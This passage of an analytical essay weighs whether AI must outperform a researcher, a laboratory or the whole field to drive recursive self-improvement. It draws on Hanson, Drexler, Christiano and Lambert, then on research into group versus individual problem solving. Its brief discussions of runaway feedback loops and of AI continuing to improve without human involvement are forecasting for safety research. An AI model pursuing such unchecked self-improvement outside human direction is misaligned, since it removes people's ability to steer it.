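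Yudkowsky attacks the general principle that seems to underlie the argument, which is that no single agency can get much further on a problem than civilization has with great effort. This is false for chess and Go. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself, so anyone who thinks AI design is different has to explain why.

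A game of Go takes very little compute to simulate and has a clear winner, while testing an idea for a frontier model can take weeks on thousands of chips. AlphaGo Zero also outdid the field only at playing Go, and people at DeepMind still had to build the program. So the example refutes the general principle without showing that AI research is like Go. Some AI research probably is, since a computer can quickly check whether a piece of code runs faster.

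Chollet also held that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but used ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. He thinks that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. Both numbers are only guesses, and the second looks low today, given how much recent progress has relied on more computing. But for Chollet to be right, faster thinking would have to make almost no difference to the speed of progress, and it is hard to see why that would be so.

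The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with more of the essay. He accepts that the individuals who changed history rarely did it by intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a prodigy whose later life was rather sad. But he disagrees about the pace, arguing that science speeds up because scientists use its results to do more science, as when quantum physics helps people build better computers. He adds that simulating a larger, faster population of even average humans would speed up discovery.

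This last point implies faster progress even when the unit is a population. So the strong claim, even if true, would show only that an intelligence explosion needs something like an artificial civilization, not that it is impossible. Whether such a civilization is far off depends on how much it costs to run one. Barak himself expects the acceleration to come from better tools, not simulated people.

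### TSMC and the field threshold

The best example for the strong claim is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced AI chips and has about 90,000 employees. In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball points out that much of the company's knowledge is not on the internet, and that Taiwanese law forbids making some of it public. Some of it cannot be written down. No single employee has all of TSMC's knowledge, and it exists only in the network of people who work there. Ball compares this to the "knowledge problem" of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge is spread among so many people that no central planner could collect it.

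An expert told Fortune (2024) that chipmaking relies heavily on tacit knowledge and is "much more artisanal than most people realize". IESE Insight, a business school publication, describes TSMC's manufacturing innovation as a long series of small improvements, with few breakthroughs. A single brilliant insight like general relativity probably wouldn't be enough to overtake TSMC, because its lead consists of thousands of small things that its engineers learned by running factories.

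An AI could therefore pass the individual threshold, and even the organization threshold, and still be well below the field threshold. It might design better training methods than any laboratory without knowing why one machine in Taiwan produces more faulty chips than the machine next to it. To find out, it would have to run experiments in the factory. Ball thinks that in complex systems no amount of intelligence can replace such experiments. He doubts, for example, that any superintelligence could look at a dry planet about to get rain and predict exactly where its rivers will run in fifty years.

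The example is weaker as an argument that self-improvement can't start until AI reaches the field threshold. AI systems can look for better algorithms on existing chips, and TSMC will presumably keep selling new ones. The company's hidden knowledge becomes an obstacle if the AI has lost access to the supply chain, or if software progress has gone as far as existing chips allow and further progress needs chips faster than people can make them. In the second case, this obstacle would limit how far or how fast self-improvement goes, but it wouldn't stop it from starting.

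Ball uses TSMC to argue against the idea that intelligence is the only bottleneck and that everything else will follow at once when AI removes it. He isn't arguing that AI will stay below human level, and he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. TSMC is good evidence that intelligence isn't the only bottleneck, but much weaker evidence about whether AI can outperform a software laboratory.

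### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further than Chollet in one respect. They think it is almost certainly wrong to picture a single enormous mind improving itself, and they doubt that "human scale" has a definite meaning, because human intelligence is already collective.

Their evidence is partly historical. They argue that each earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new kind of social unit, not from better brains. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy allowed institutions to do things that no member fully understood. For example, the Sumerian accounting system worked even though a scribe who kept grain accounts didn't grasp what it did for the economy.

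We can't learn much about better minds from this history, though, because human brains changed little during most of it. Where brains did differ, the results seem to have differed enormously. Hall notes that chimpanzees have many of our genes and live in groups, but they number only about 100,000 and have a few simple tools. Neanderthal technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. Social organization doesn't seem to explain why humans outdid chimpanzees, though it may explain why modern Europe outdid ancient Sumer. An AI could have an advantage over us in both ability and organization.

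The other evidence comes from AI models. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their thinking before they answer, produce something like a debate among several points of view, although nobody trained them to do so. Models rewarded only for correct answers developed more of this conversational style, and when the researchers strengthened it, accuracy on hard problems improved.

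Evans and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning is social even inside one system. It might also make the threshold of outperforming individual researchers more important. If one model can get some of the benefits of a group by generating arguments between different voices, the gap between the best individual AI and a team is smaller than the gap between the best person and a team. How much smaller depends on whether those voices really disagree, which they may not, since they all come from the same weights.

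Evans and colleagues don't claim that AI must outdo the whole field, so none of the three claims exactly matches their view. They expect billions of people to work with even more AI agents in changing combinations, with some people directing many agents and some agents serving many people. AI might then never outperform the human field, because a purely human field would no longer exist.

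## The view that there is no single threshold

Supporters of a third view expect humans and AI systems to improve AI together, with AI doing more of the work each year and progress speeding up gradually. AI may at some point outperform any individual researcher, and later a whole laboratory, but they think neither date will matter much because AI will already be doing most of the work by then. Although they expect the acceleration to be gradual, some supporters expect growth to become far faster than any in history.

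### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson argued for something like this in a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and plans to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

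Hanson thought the main disagreement was about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small parts that developers can add or share). If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers follow common standards, the whole AI industry could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. To do that, a project would need a long run of architectural insights, each making it good enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold (2^20), and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

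In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson compares minds to cities. Cities work well by getting a lot of details right, so nobody worries that someone will discover a brilliant theory of cities, build one perfect city and take over the world with the proceeds. If minds are like that too, it makes little sense to ask whether one machine can beat one laboratory, because the machine would improve mainly by using what thousands of other people and systems had found, as laboratories already do.

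Hanson later listed fifteen arguments against a sudden "local" explosion, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. One is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. If so, a machine that matched one genius would matter less. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

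Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that AI systems with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. He also said it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. The second point is right, but Hanson could accept most of it, because he thought the world economy might well start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster within a century.

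Later developments have counted against both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he liked Cyc, a project to write common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text instead. But that text is a large part of the human "content heritage" that Hanson said an AI would have to inherit, and developers settled on a common design, the transformer, which makes improvements easier to share than Yudkowsky expected.

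### Automation task by task

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that recursive improvement doesn't need a "self" at all. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires a mind that can do everything. Drexler's argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit.
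2. The parts of AI research that AI doesn't yet do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

Each automated task helps people build better AI, which helps them automate the next task. People gradually move from technical work to describing what they want and evaluating what they get. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how much progress each hour of human effort could yield, so the process could become very fast without any one system redesigning itself.

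Drexler expected much of this work to go to specialized tools, whereas AI companies now give a lot of it to general-purpose agents. That counts against his claim that general agents have no natural role in AI research, but a general agent can still take over the work one task at a time. The argument's weakness is instead that it does not address how much the last few tasks would matter. Even if AI can eventually do every task, it might do most of them in 2027 and the last few much later.

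The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar "boring picture" in a 2022 comment on Soares and Bensinger's *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* He argued that improving AI is one human activity among many, so AI should overtake people at it roughly when it overtakes them at other activities. He guessed, using numbers he called made up, that AI would be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. People would keep contributing to AI research wherever AI was weak, and progress would accelerate continuously, over years rather than decades.

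Christiano contrasted this with a picture in which everything depends on *k*, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If *k* is 0.9, one improvement leads to a chain of about ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) before dying out. If *k* is 1.1, the chain grows forever, so a single innovation that pushes *k* past 1 could set off an explosion. On the boring picture, *k* is above 1 well before takeoff, and the important factor is how quickly each round of improvement follows the last.

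He also predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year elsewhere in the economy. His median guess was about $1 trillion. If AI research sped up greatly while AI remained unimportant in the rest of the economy, that would be strong evidence against the boring picture.

People who replied to Christiano thought that intelligence has thresholds. Chimpanzees do no science, while humans developed physics, biology and economics within a few centuries, using the same kind of brain for all three, so an AI that could do one science might suddenly be able to do them all. This is some reason to expect surprises. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, while companies constantly train and test their models on research tasks, so the companies would probably notice many intermediate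 stages.

### Keeping people in the research

Some supporters of the third view think that people both will and should stay involved. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers train AI specifically to collaborate with human researchers, from choosing problems and building benchmarks to running experiments and analyzing errors. They expect this to be safer than autonomous self-improvement, because people can steer at each step, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. They point out that past breakthroughs took researchers much effort and many dead ends, and often combined new data with new methods, as when the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures made AlexNet possible.

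The paper argues for a research program but doesn't test it, so its claim about speed depends on human and AI skills staying complementary. That is plausible while AI is bad at some parts of research. Once AI is better than people at all of them, waiting for people would slow the work, and the case for including them would have to be based on safety. Weston and Foerster themselves expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself.

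In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees that AI is becoming central to building AI, but he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Part of the friction comes from how narrow the automatable work is. Agents can lower a model's error on one test, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1–3% of performance. In an earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress*, he says his team found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, and an agent set to improve mathematics scores might never have tried those examples.

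Lambert also doubts that more agents will help for long. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four of them, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, leaders at AI companies will still decide who gets computing power, and Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI use billions of dollars' worth of it entirely on its own.

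The point about 400 tasks is weaker than it looks, because chief executives don't think of daily tasks for 4,000 employees either. They rely on managers, and AI systems could manage other AI systems. Lambert says that the models will soon hit the same limit, but he gives little argument for it. One reader at Interconnects asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck", and another suggested that developers could turn much of research into tasks that are easy to check, which AI already does well. If they can, a lot of the friction Lambert describes might disappear.

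### The last human tasks

Suppose that a research project takes a year, and that AI learns to do a share *s* of the work in almost no time. People do the rest at their usual speed, and the tasks cannot substitute for one another, so extra AI work can't make up for missing human work. The project now takes 1 − *s* years, which means that progress is

speed = 1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast as before. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If AI does its share *v* times as fast as people rather than instantly, the speed is 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*v*).

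| Share of the work AI does | Speed if AI's share takes no time | Speed if AI is 50 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 8.5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 34 times |
| 100% | No limit | 50 times |

The share *s* measures working time. A company whose AI writes 90% of its code has not reached *s* = 90%, because its researchers do a lot besides writing code.

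The remaining tasks may well be organizational. Suppose a project's staff spend 90 days writing code, running experiments and analyzing data, and 10 days deciding what to try, allocating chips and judging whether the results are real. If AI cuts the 90 days to almost nothing, the project takes about 10 days. After that, an even better coder would save almost no time, and only faster or better decisions would help. An AI could then be better than every researcher at the company and still have to wait for people to make those decisions. The AI Security Institute's finding that people still set priorities and judge results suggests that AI companies are heading toward this situation.

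The cap is less rigid in practice, since a company can hold shorter meetings and accept more mistakes. Tasks can also partly substitute for one another. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of *AI 2027*, one participant concedes that excellent choices of experiment can partly make up for slow coding. Growth can also continue for a long time before the cap limits it. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses an economic model in which the slowest-improving task determines growth in the long run, but partial automation can first bring decades of double-digit growth. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, however, accepts that any remaining human tasks would have to be few to avoid slowing things down a lot.

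### A threshold at full automation

The strongest objection to the third view comes from the same formula. Raising AI's share from 50% to 51% raises the cap on speed only from 2 to 2.04, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the cap from 50 to 100, and at 100% there is no cap. So gradual automation could still have an abrupt effect. Forethought describes the hypothesis that full automation is a critical threshold, beyond which AI improves AI in a runaway feedback loop. In *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable and being actually automated will be approximately one day*, one participant suggests that 99% is just the end of a gradual shift, and another answers that the last step is much bigger than the ones before it.

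The size of the last step depends on how fast AI does the remaining tasks. If AI works 50 times as fast as people, going from 99% to 100% raises the speed only from 34 to 50. AI is also unlikely to go straight from being unable to do a task to doing it instantly. Suppose it does 90% of a project instantly but takes ten times as long as people to do the other 10%. If the project takes a human laboratory without AI one year, an all-AI laboratory would also need 0.1 × 10 = 1 year, so it would have reached the organization threshold. But a mixed laboratory, where people do that 10%, would finish in a tenth of a year. A sensible company would therefore keep its people, and nobody would notice that AI had crossed the threshold.

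When AI later becomes as fast as people at the last 10%, the company can replace them, but the speedup stays at ten times. The third view is right that there is no jump at this point. But AI improves much faster than people do, so from then on every improvement in AI can speed up all of the work, including the decisions that used to hold it back. The threshold is therefore a change in how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress, and it can come well after AI matches a human laboratory. Limits on computing power could still keep that progress from becoming explosive.

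### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

1. Does a group solve research problems better than its best member would alone? If the advantage is small, AI that matches one top researcher is already close to matching a laboratory.
2. How much does each extra copy of the same AI add? If the copies mostly repeat one another's ideas and mistakes, AI could pass the individual threshold long before the organization threshold.
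3. Is AI taking over the choice of research directions, the allocation of computing power and the judging of results as quickly as it took over coding? If these tasks lag far behind, people will set the pace for a long time, as Lambert expects.
4. As AI does more of a laboratory's work, does the laboratory's progress speed up smoothly? A smooth rise would fit the third view, while a long plateau followed by a jump would suggest that a threshold matters.
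5. Do improvements come from many contributors and spread quickly between companies? If they do, Hanson is right that the whole industry is the thing to watch. If one company can keep its best methods secret and stay ahead by using them, it matters a great deal when that company's AI can do without the rest of the field.

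## Whether groups reason better than their best members

Psychologists have studied whether groups have a general ability of their own and whether a group can outperform its best member. Only research on the second question can show whether an AI that matches a laboratory's top researcher is still behind the laboratory, but people often cite research on general group ability as if it answered that question too.

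### A general ability of groups

The best-known evidence comes from *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), in which Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, discussed moral dilemmas, negotiated and set priorities. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Woolley and colleagues attributed this to a "c factor", a general ability of the group analogous to the g factor for general intelligence in individuals.

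To extract such a factor, researchers put the scores for every task on a common scale and calculate how strongly each pair of tasks correlates. They then look for the weighted sum of the tasks that captures as much of the variation among groups as any single number can. In the simplest version of the method, if there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, this first factor accounts for

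share of variance = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

| Number of tasks | Share if the tasks are unrelated | Share if every correlation is 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 51% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% |

In the first study, the c factor accounted for 43% of the variance. That is a modest result, because the factor would account for 20% even if the five tasks were unrelated, and an average correlation of about 0.29 between tasks is enough to reach 43%. But *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that the factor correlated at 0.52 with how well the groups later played checkers against a computer, and at 0.28 with performance on a design task in the second study.

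The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. The c factor correlated at only 0.15 with their average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group, which account for about 2% and 4% of the variance. Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation, if more of them were women, and if they were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If this is right, a laboratory's ability might depend mostly on how its people work together, and testing people or an AI system individually would not measure that.

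Later work by the same researchers supports the c factor. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel and colleagues) found it both in groups that met in person and in groups that could only type to each other. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, and the c factor accounted for 44% of the variance. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers works, how a group collaborated was about twice as important as individual skill for predicting the c factor. But the measure of collaboration included how well members coordinated their work and matched their contributions to their skills, which seems close to measuring how well they did the tasks.

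### Disputes over the c factor

Researchers outside this circle have had much less success. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 106 groups and found that the members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, compared with 2% in the 2010 paper. Chance can't explain that gap. The 2010 paper covered 192 groups, so the usual margin of error around its correlation of 0.15 reaches only about 0.29, or 8% of the variance. Differences in the tasks, the participants or the statistical methods must account for most of the disagreement.

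*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalyzed six earlier samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. It also suggested two ways the correlations could arise even if groups have no special ability. Some groups may not have tried, which would lower their scores on every task. And because the same people do every task, a group with able members will tend to do well on all of them. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018), Woolley, Kim and Malone replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence and that the data supported neither explanation, though they agreed that the field needed better measures.

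In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) found that across 14 studies, every attempt to reproduce the c factor that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. The c factor did predict performance on separate tasks, with an average correlation of 0.26 across 857 groups. Members' average IQ barely did, at 0.06, but that figure comes from only five samples, and three older meta-analyses found a correlation of about 0.28 with group performance. Rowe and colleagues estimated that around 80% of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they tested.

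One of the usual criteria for a c factor is also too easy to meet. It requires the first factor to account for 30% to 50% of the variance, but with three tasks the share can't fall below 33%. Jordan Barlow's unpublished thesis, which Rowe and colleagues include, used three tasks, and the first factor in its control condition accounted for exactly 33%.

Rowe's own later experiment didn't find a single factor either. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups, and two factors fitted the results better than one. The two factors resembled the standard categories of crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems). However, 29 groups are very few for this kind of analysis, and two of the five tests were vocabulary tests, so a separate factor for knowledge is not surprising. A review by Graf-Drasch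 and colleagues, which Rowe and colleagues describe, offers a possible compromise in which there is a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity.

Groups that do well on one puzzle-like task probably tend to do well on others, but it is unclear how much of this is due to anything beyond the intelligence of their members.

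Even a firmly established c factor would not show that groups do better than individuals, because it only compares groups with other groups. If every group in the 2010 experiment had scored half as high on every task, the correlations between tasks, and therefore the c factor, would be the same, but the groups might have done worse than any of their members would have done alone. To find out whether groups do better than individuals, researchers have to test individuals on the same task.

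### Groups against their best member

Synergy is what a group gains by working together. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) distinguishes weak synergy, where a group does better than its average member, from strong synergy, where it does better than its best member.

Weak synergy is easy to get, and it doesn't require any exchange of ideas. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people solves it is

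1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%.

So a group of four could look three times as good as an individual just by handing in whichever member's answer was right. In a 1932 experiment that AI Impacts describes, groups of four greatly outperformed individuals, mostly by solving the problems more often, as this calculation would predict. The groups also showed some sign of real teamwork. On problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

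To separate teamwork from this kind of luck, researchers compare each real group with a nominal group, the same number of people working separately. A real group shows strong synergy if it outperforms the best person in the nominal group.

The clearest case of strong synergy comes from code-breaking puzzles. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin and colleagues assigned the ten digits to ten letters at random, and participants had to work out which letter stood for which digit. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + B, and learned the answer in letters. They then guessed the value of one letter and learned whether they were right. Clever sums reveal much more than simple ones. For example, the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so anyone who adds all ten letters learns at once which letters stand for 4 and 5.

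Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did worse than all the larger groups.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, ran a similar experiment with 90 students. Groups of three solved the code in 6.7 trials on average, compared with 8.5 for the best of three individuals. Pairs needed 8.9, the same as the best of two individuals. Wiley and Jensen think groups of three were better at checking themselves. 20% of these groups proposed a sum they had in effect already tried, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. There were only ten groups of three, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the result agrees with the larger experiment.

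This task resembles one part of AI research quite closely. Each trial is an experiment, and doing well depends on choosing experiments that reveal a lot. A group of three uses three people's time to save a couple of trials, which would be worthwhile if each trial tied up thousands of chips for a week, but not if trials used no resources.

Other tasks are less favorable to groups. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and rules governed who could live near whom. The problems ranged from six students, four rooms and two rules to 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. After 1,200 people had done some problems alone, 828 of them did five more, either alone or in groups of three that could chat by text.

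Groups produced better solutions than a random individual, but slightly worse ones than the person with the best earlier scores in a nominal group. Groups had more of an advantage in speed. On the hardest problems, they were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient (score divided by time) than the most efficient individual. On the simplest problems, they were less efficient than the people with the best records.

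Efficiency here mostly reflects speed, because scores mostly fell between 80% and 100% of the maximum, while average times tripled from the easiest problem to the hardest. It is also based on elapsed time rather than total labor. A group of three would have to finish three times as fast as one person to use the same amount of labor.

In *The Task Space*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with many more kinds of task. They had 1,231 people do 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. They compared each group with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone. The real groups beat a random member of the nominal group on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat its best member on only five, and in 26% of all combinations of task, difficulty and group size. Compared with that best member, groups ranged from three times worse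 to 60% better.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could show that an answer was correct. A group solves an anagram as soon as one member does, because the others can see that the answer is right. Groups also did relatively well on creative tasks and on tasks that they could divide into parts. They did badly when nobody could be sure which answers were good. For example, making words from letters and writing advertisements are both creative tasks, but groups beat the best individual only at the first. This is because anyone can check whether a word exists, while nobody knows in advance which advertisement will work.

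Difficulty had no consistent effect on the group's advantage. Hu and colleagues confirmed that harder room-assignment problems favor groups, at least over an average individual, but in a game of Whac-a-Mole the group's advantage shrank as the game got harder. So the room-assignment result doesn't justify the general claim that groups are better at complex problems.

How a group makes decisions also affects whether it outperforms its best member. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, 2014) describes an experiment in which 333 students, in groups of about four, ranked 15 items by their importance for survival. Groups that chose their own way of deciding did about 2.5 points worse than their best member on average. Groups that had learned, through an analogy, a rule of identifying the best did about three points better than their best member. The results varied a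 lot within each condition, but a small change in instructions was enough to move the average from worse than the best member to better.

### Process losses and brainstorming

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave a simple account of why groups disappoint:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Potential productivity is what the members could achieve if they combined their abilities perfectly. Process losses are what they lose by working together, for example by waiting for each other, arguing, or leaving the work to someone else. Later researchers added process gains, such as catching one another's mistakes.

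Almaatouq and colleagues could measure both because their software recorded the time of every move. Groups found their first solution sooner than individuals did, and on hard problems they also found their best solution sooner. But they lost time after finding their best solution, because they kept trying alternatives and then took longer to agree to submit one. These losses were about the same at every level of difficulty, while the gains grew with difficulty, so working in a group had a net benefit only on the harder problems.

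Groups also tried more solutions than individuals, and more varied ones, but about 14% of the time they submitted something worse than the best solution they had found. The highest-scoring individuals did this only 6% of the time. Saving the best solution automatically would prevent this, and a leader with the power to decide might reduce the delays. AI developers could easily build both into a group of agents.

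Some losses come from reduced effort. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, 47 teams of between one and 32 people worked on a realistic crisis-mapping task, and people in teams put in less effort than people working alone. A head count therefore overstates how much labor a team supplies, although collaboration can make up for the lost effort. Copies of an AI might avoid this weakness, since they presumably wouldn't slack off when others were working on the same problem.

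Watson and colleagues studied groups that worked together for more than 30 hours with course grades at stake. The results strongly favored group decisions. Practice and a real incentive may remove much of the process loss seen in groups of strangers.

Brainstorming is the standard example of process loss. In a study of 12 groups at Yale University, cited by Janssens and colleagues, the groups produced significantly fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, whose ideas the researchers then pooled. People in a group have to take turns to speak, and they may worry about how others will judge their ideas.

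This seems to conflict with the finding of Hu and colleagues that groups do relatively well on creative tasks, but they compared groups with the best individual rather than with the same number of people working separately. When their participants thought of ways to sort food into categories, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Suppose the best of three people has 20 ideas alone and the other two have 15 each. A group of three with 32 ideas beats the best individual, but the three people working separately would have 40 different ideas even if a fifth of their 50 were duplicates.

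For AI, comparing a group with the pooled work of individuals is at least as important as comparing it with its best member. A company can have many copies of an AI work separately and pool their ideas, as in a nominal group, though the copies might produce many more duplicate ideas than people would.

### Kasparov and the outside competitor

A group has strong synergy when it outperforms its best member, but a laboratory with strong synergy could still be outperformed by an AI from outside it. In Garry Kasparov's 1999 game against the World, the World team had strong synergy by Yudkowsky's account, but it lost because Kasparov was better than the team.

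An AI that only equaled a laboratory's best researcher would do worse than a laboratory with strong synergy, but an AI as far ahead of the researchers as Kasparov was of his opponents could outperform the laboratory without running copies of itself. Good's argument depends on the AI having this kind of lead.

One game is weak evidence, though, and chess is unusually ill-suited to a crowd. The team had to agree on one move at a time, so its thousands of players couldn't divide the game among themselves, and a vote gives a weak player as much influence as a strong one. Engineers in a laboratory can work on data, chips and training methods at the same time, and managers can give more weight to the people who know most. The game shows that one exceptional person can beat a very large coordinated group at a task the group can't divide, but we shouldn't expect the same result when the group can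 divide the work.

### From small groups to laboratories

The experiments mostly involve strangers who spend minutes or hours on problems that don't require special training. Some evidence suggests that this makes groups look worse than they would in ordinary work. AI Impacts mentions a 2015 lie-detection study in which groups whose members had worked together before did better than newly formed groups, and earlier research in which newly formed groups did no better than individuals. But in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2023), pairs working on a real citizen-science task gradually improved, yet in most situations did no better than individuals.

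Laboratories can also divide work among many people, an advantage that the experiments leave out because their tasks are small enough for one person. A participant can do a room-assignment problem alone in ten minutes, whereas a frontier model is too much work for any single researcher. If a project takes 2,000 years of work by ordinary researchers, a person who is ten times as productive would need 200 years. The laboratory therefore far outperforms its best member even if its meetings accomplish nothing. AI can match this advantage with enough copies, so the experiments bear only on whether discussion and mutual checking among people add something that equally good copies working separately would lack.

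Beating the best member is a much harder test for a large group than for a small one, because the best member of a large group is likely to be more able. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three randomly chosen people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for the best of six and 3.24 for the best of a thousand. A group of three students can improve on its best member with a little help from the other two, but most people in a large laboratory might have little to add to the ideas of its best researcher. The result for groups of three therefore can't be extended to groups of three thousand. Studies of scientific publications are a better guide to what happens as teams grow, because they cover real experts and projects that last for years.

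The difference between answers that people can check and answers that they can't probably does carry over to AI research. Much of that research involves checkable problems, such as finding a bug or making code run faster. Groups can outdo their best member on these problems, because any member who finds the answer can convince the others. An AI that only equals the best programmer might therefore still do worse than a good team, at least until several copies of it work together.

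Choosing a research direction is more like writing an advertisement, since a laboratory may not learn for months whether it chose well. If groups of researchers handle that uncertainty as badly as groups of volunteers do, a committee's choices may be no better than its best member's, and an AI that matched that person's research taste would match the committee's too. The comparison is loose, because researchers can run small experiments before they commit to a direction, and their colleagues know things about the problem that they don't. But it suggests that the gap between the individual and organization thresholds could be smallest for research taste, which people usually expect AI to acquire last.

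## What team size and diversity add to scientific work

Records of papers and patents show which teams of scientists did well, but because scientists choose their collaborators, the records don't show clearly why.

### Why scientists work in teams

In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%. Team papers in science and engineering received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, the most cited papers tended to come from solo authors, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

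The advantage looks smaller per person. If 3.5 authors get 2.1 times the citations, each of them gets about 0.6 times as many as a solo author. This is rough, because scientists work on several papers at once and one great paper may be worth more than ten ordinary ones. But like the comparison with a nominal group, it compares a team with the same number of people working alone, and it suggests that teams write better papers without necessarily making better use of researchers' time.

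Some of the advantage may not come from teamwork. When a paper has more authors, they have more friends and former students between them to cite it. Removing authors' citations of their own work reduced the team advantage by only 5–10%, but that correction doesn't remove citations from friends and former students. Good researchers also attract good collaborators. Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-university research teams*, examined 4.2 million papers and found that collaborations between universities had the most impact when they included a top university.

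The best-known explanation for the growth of teams is the "burden of knowledge", which Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, built into an economic model. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. People respond by studying for longer or by specializing, and specialists have to team up to solve problems that cross their specialties. In the simplest case,

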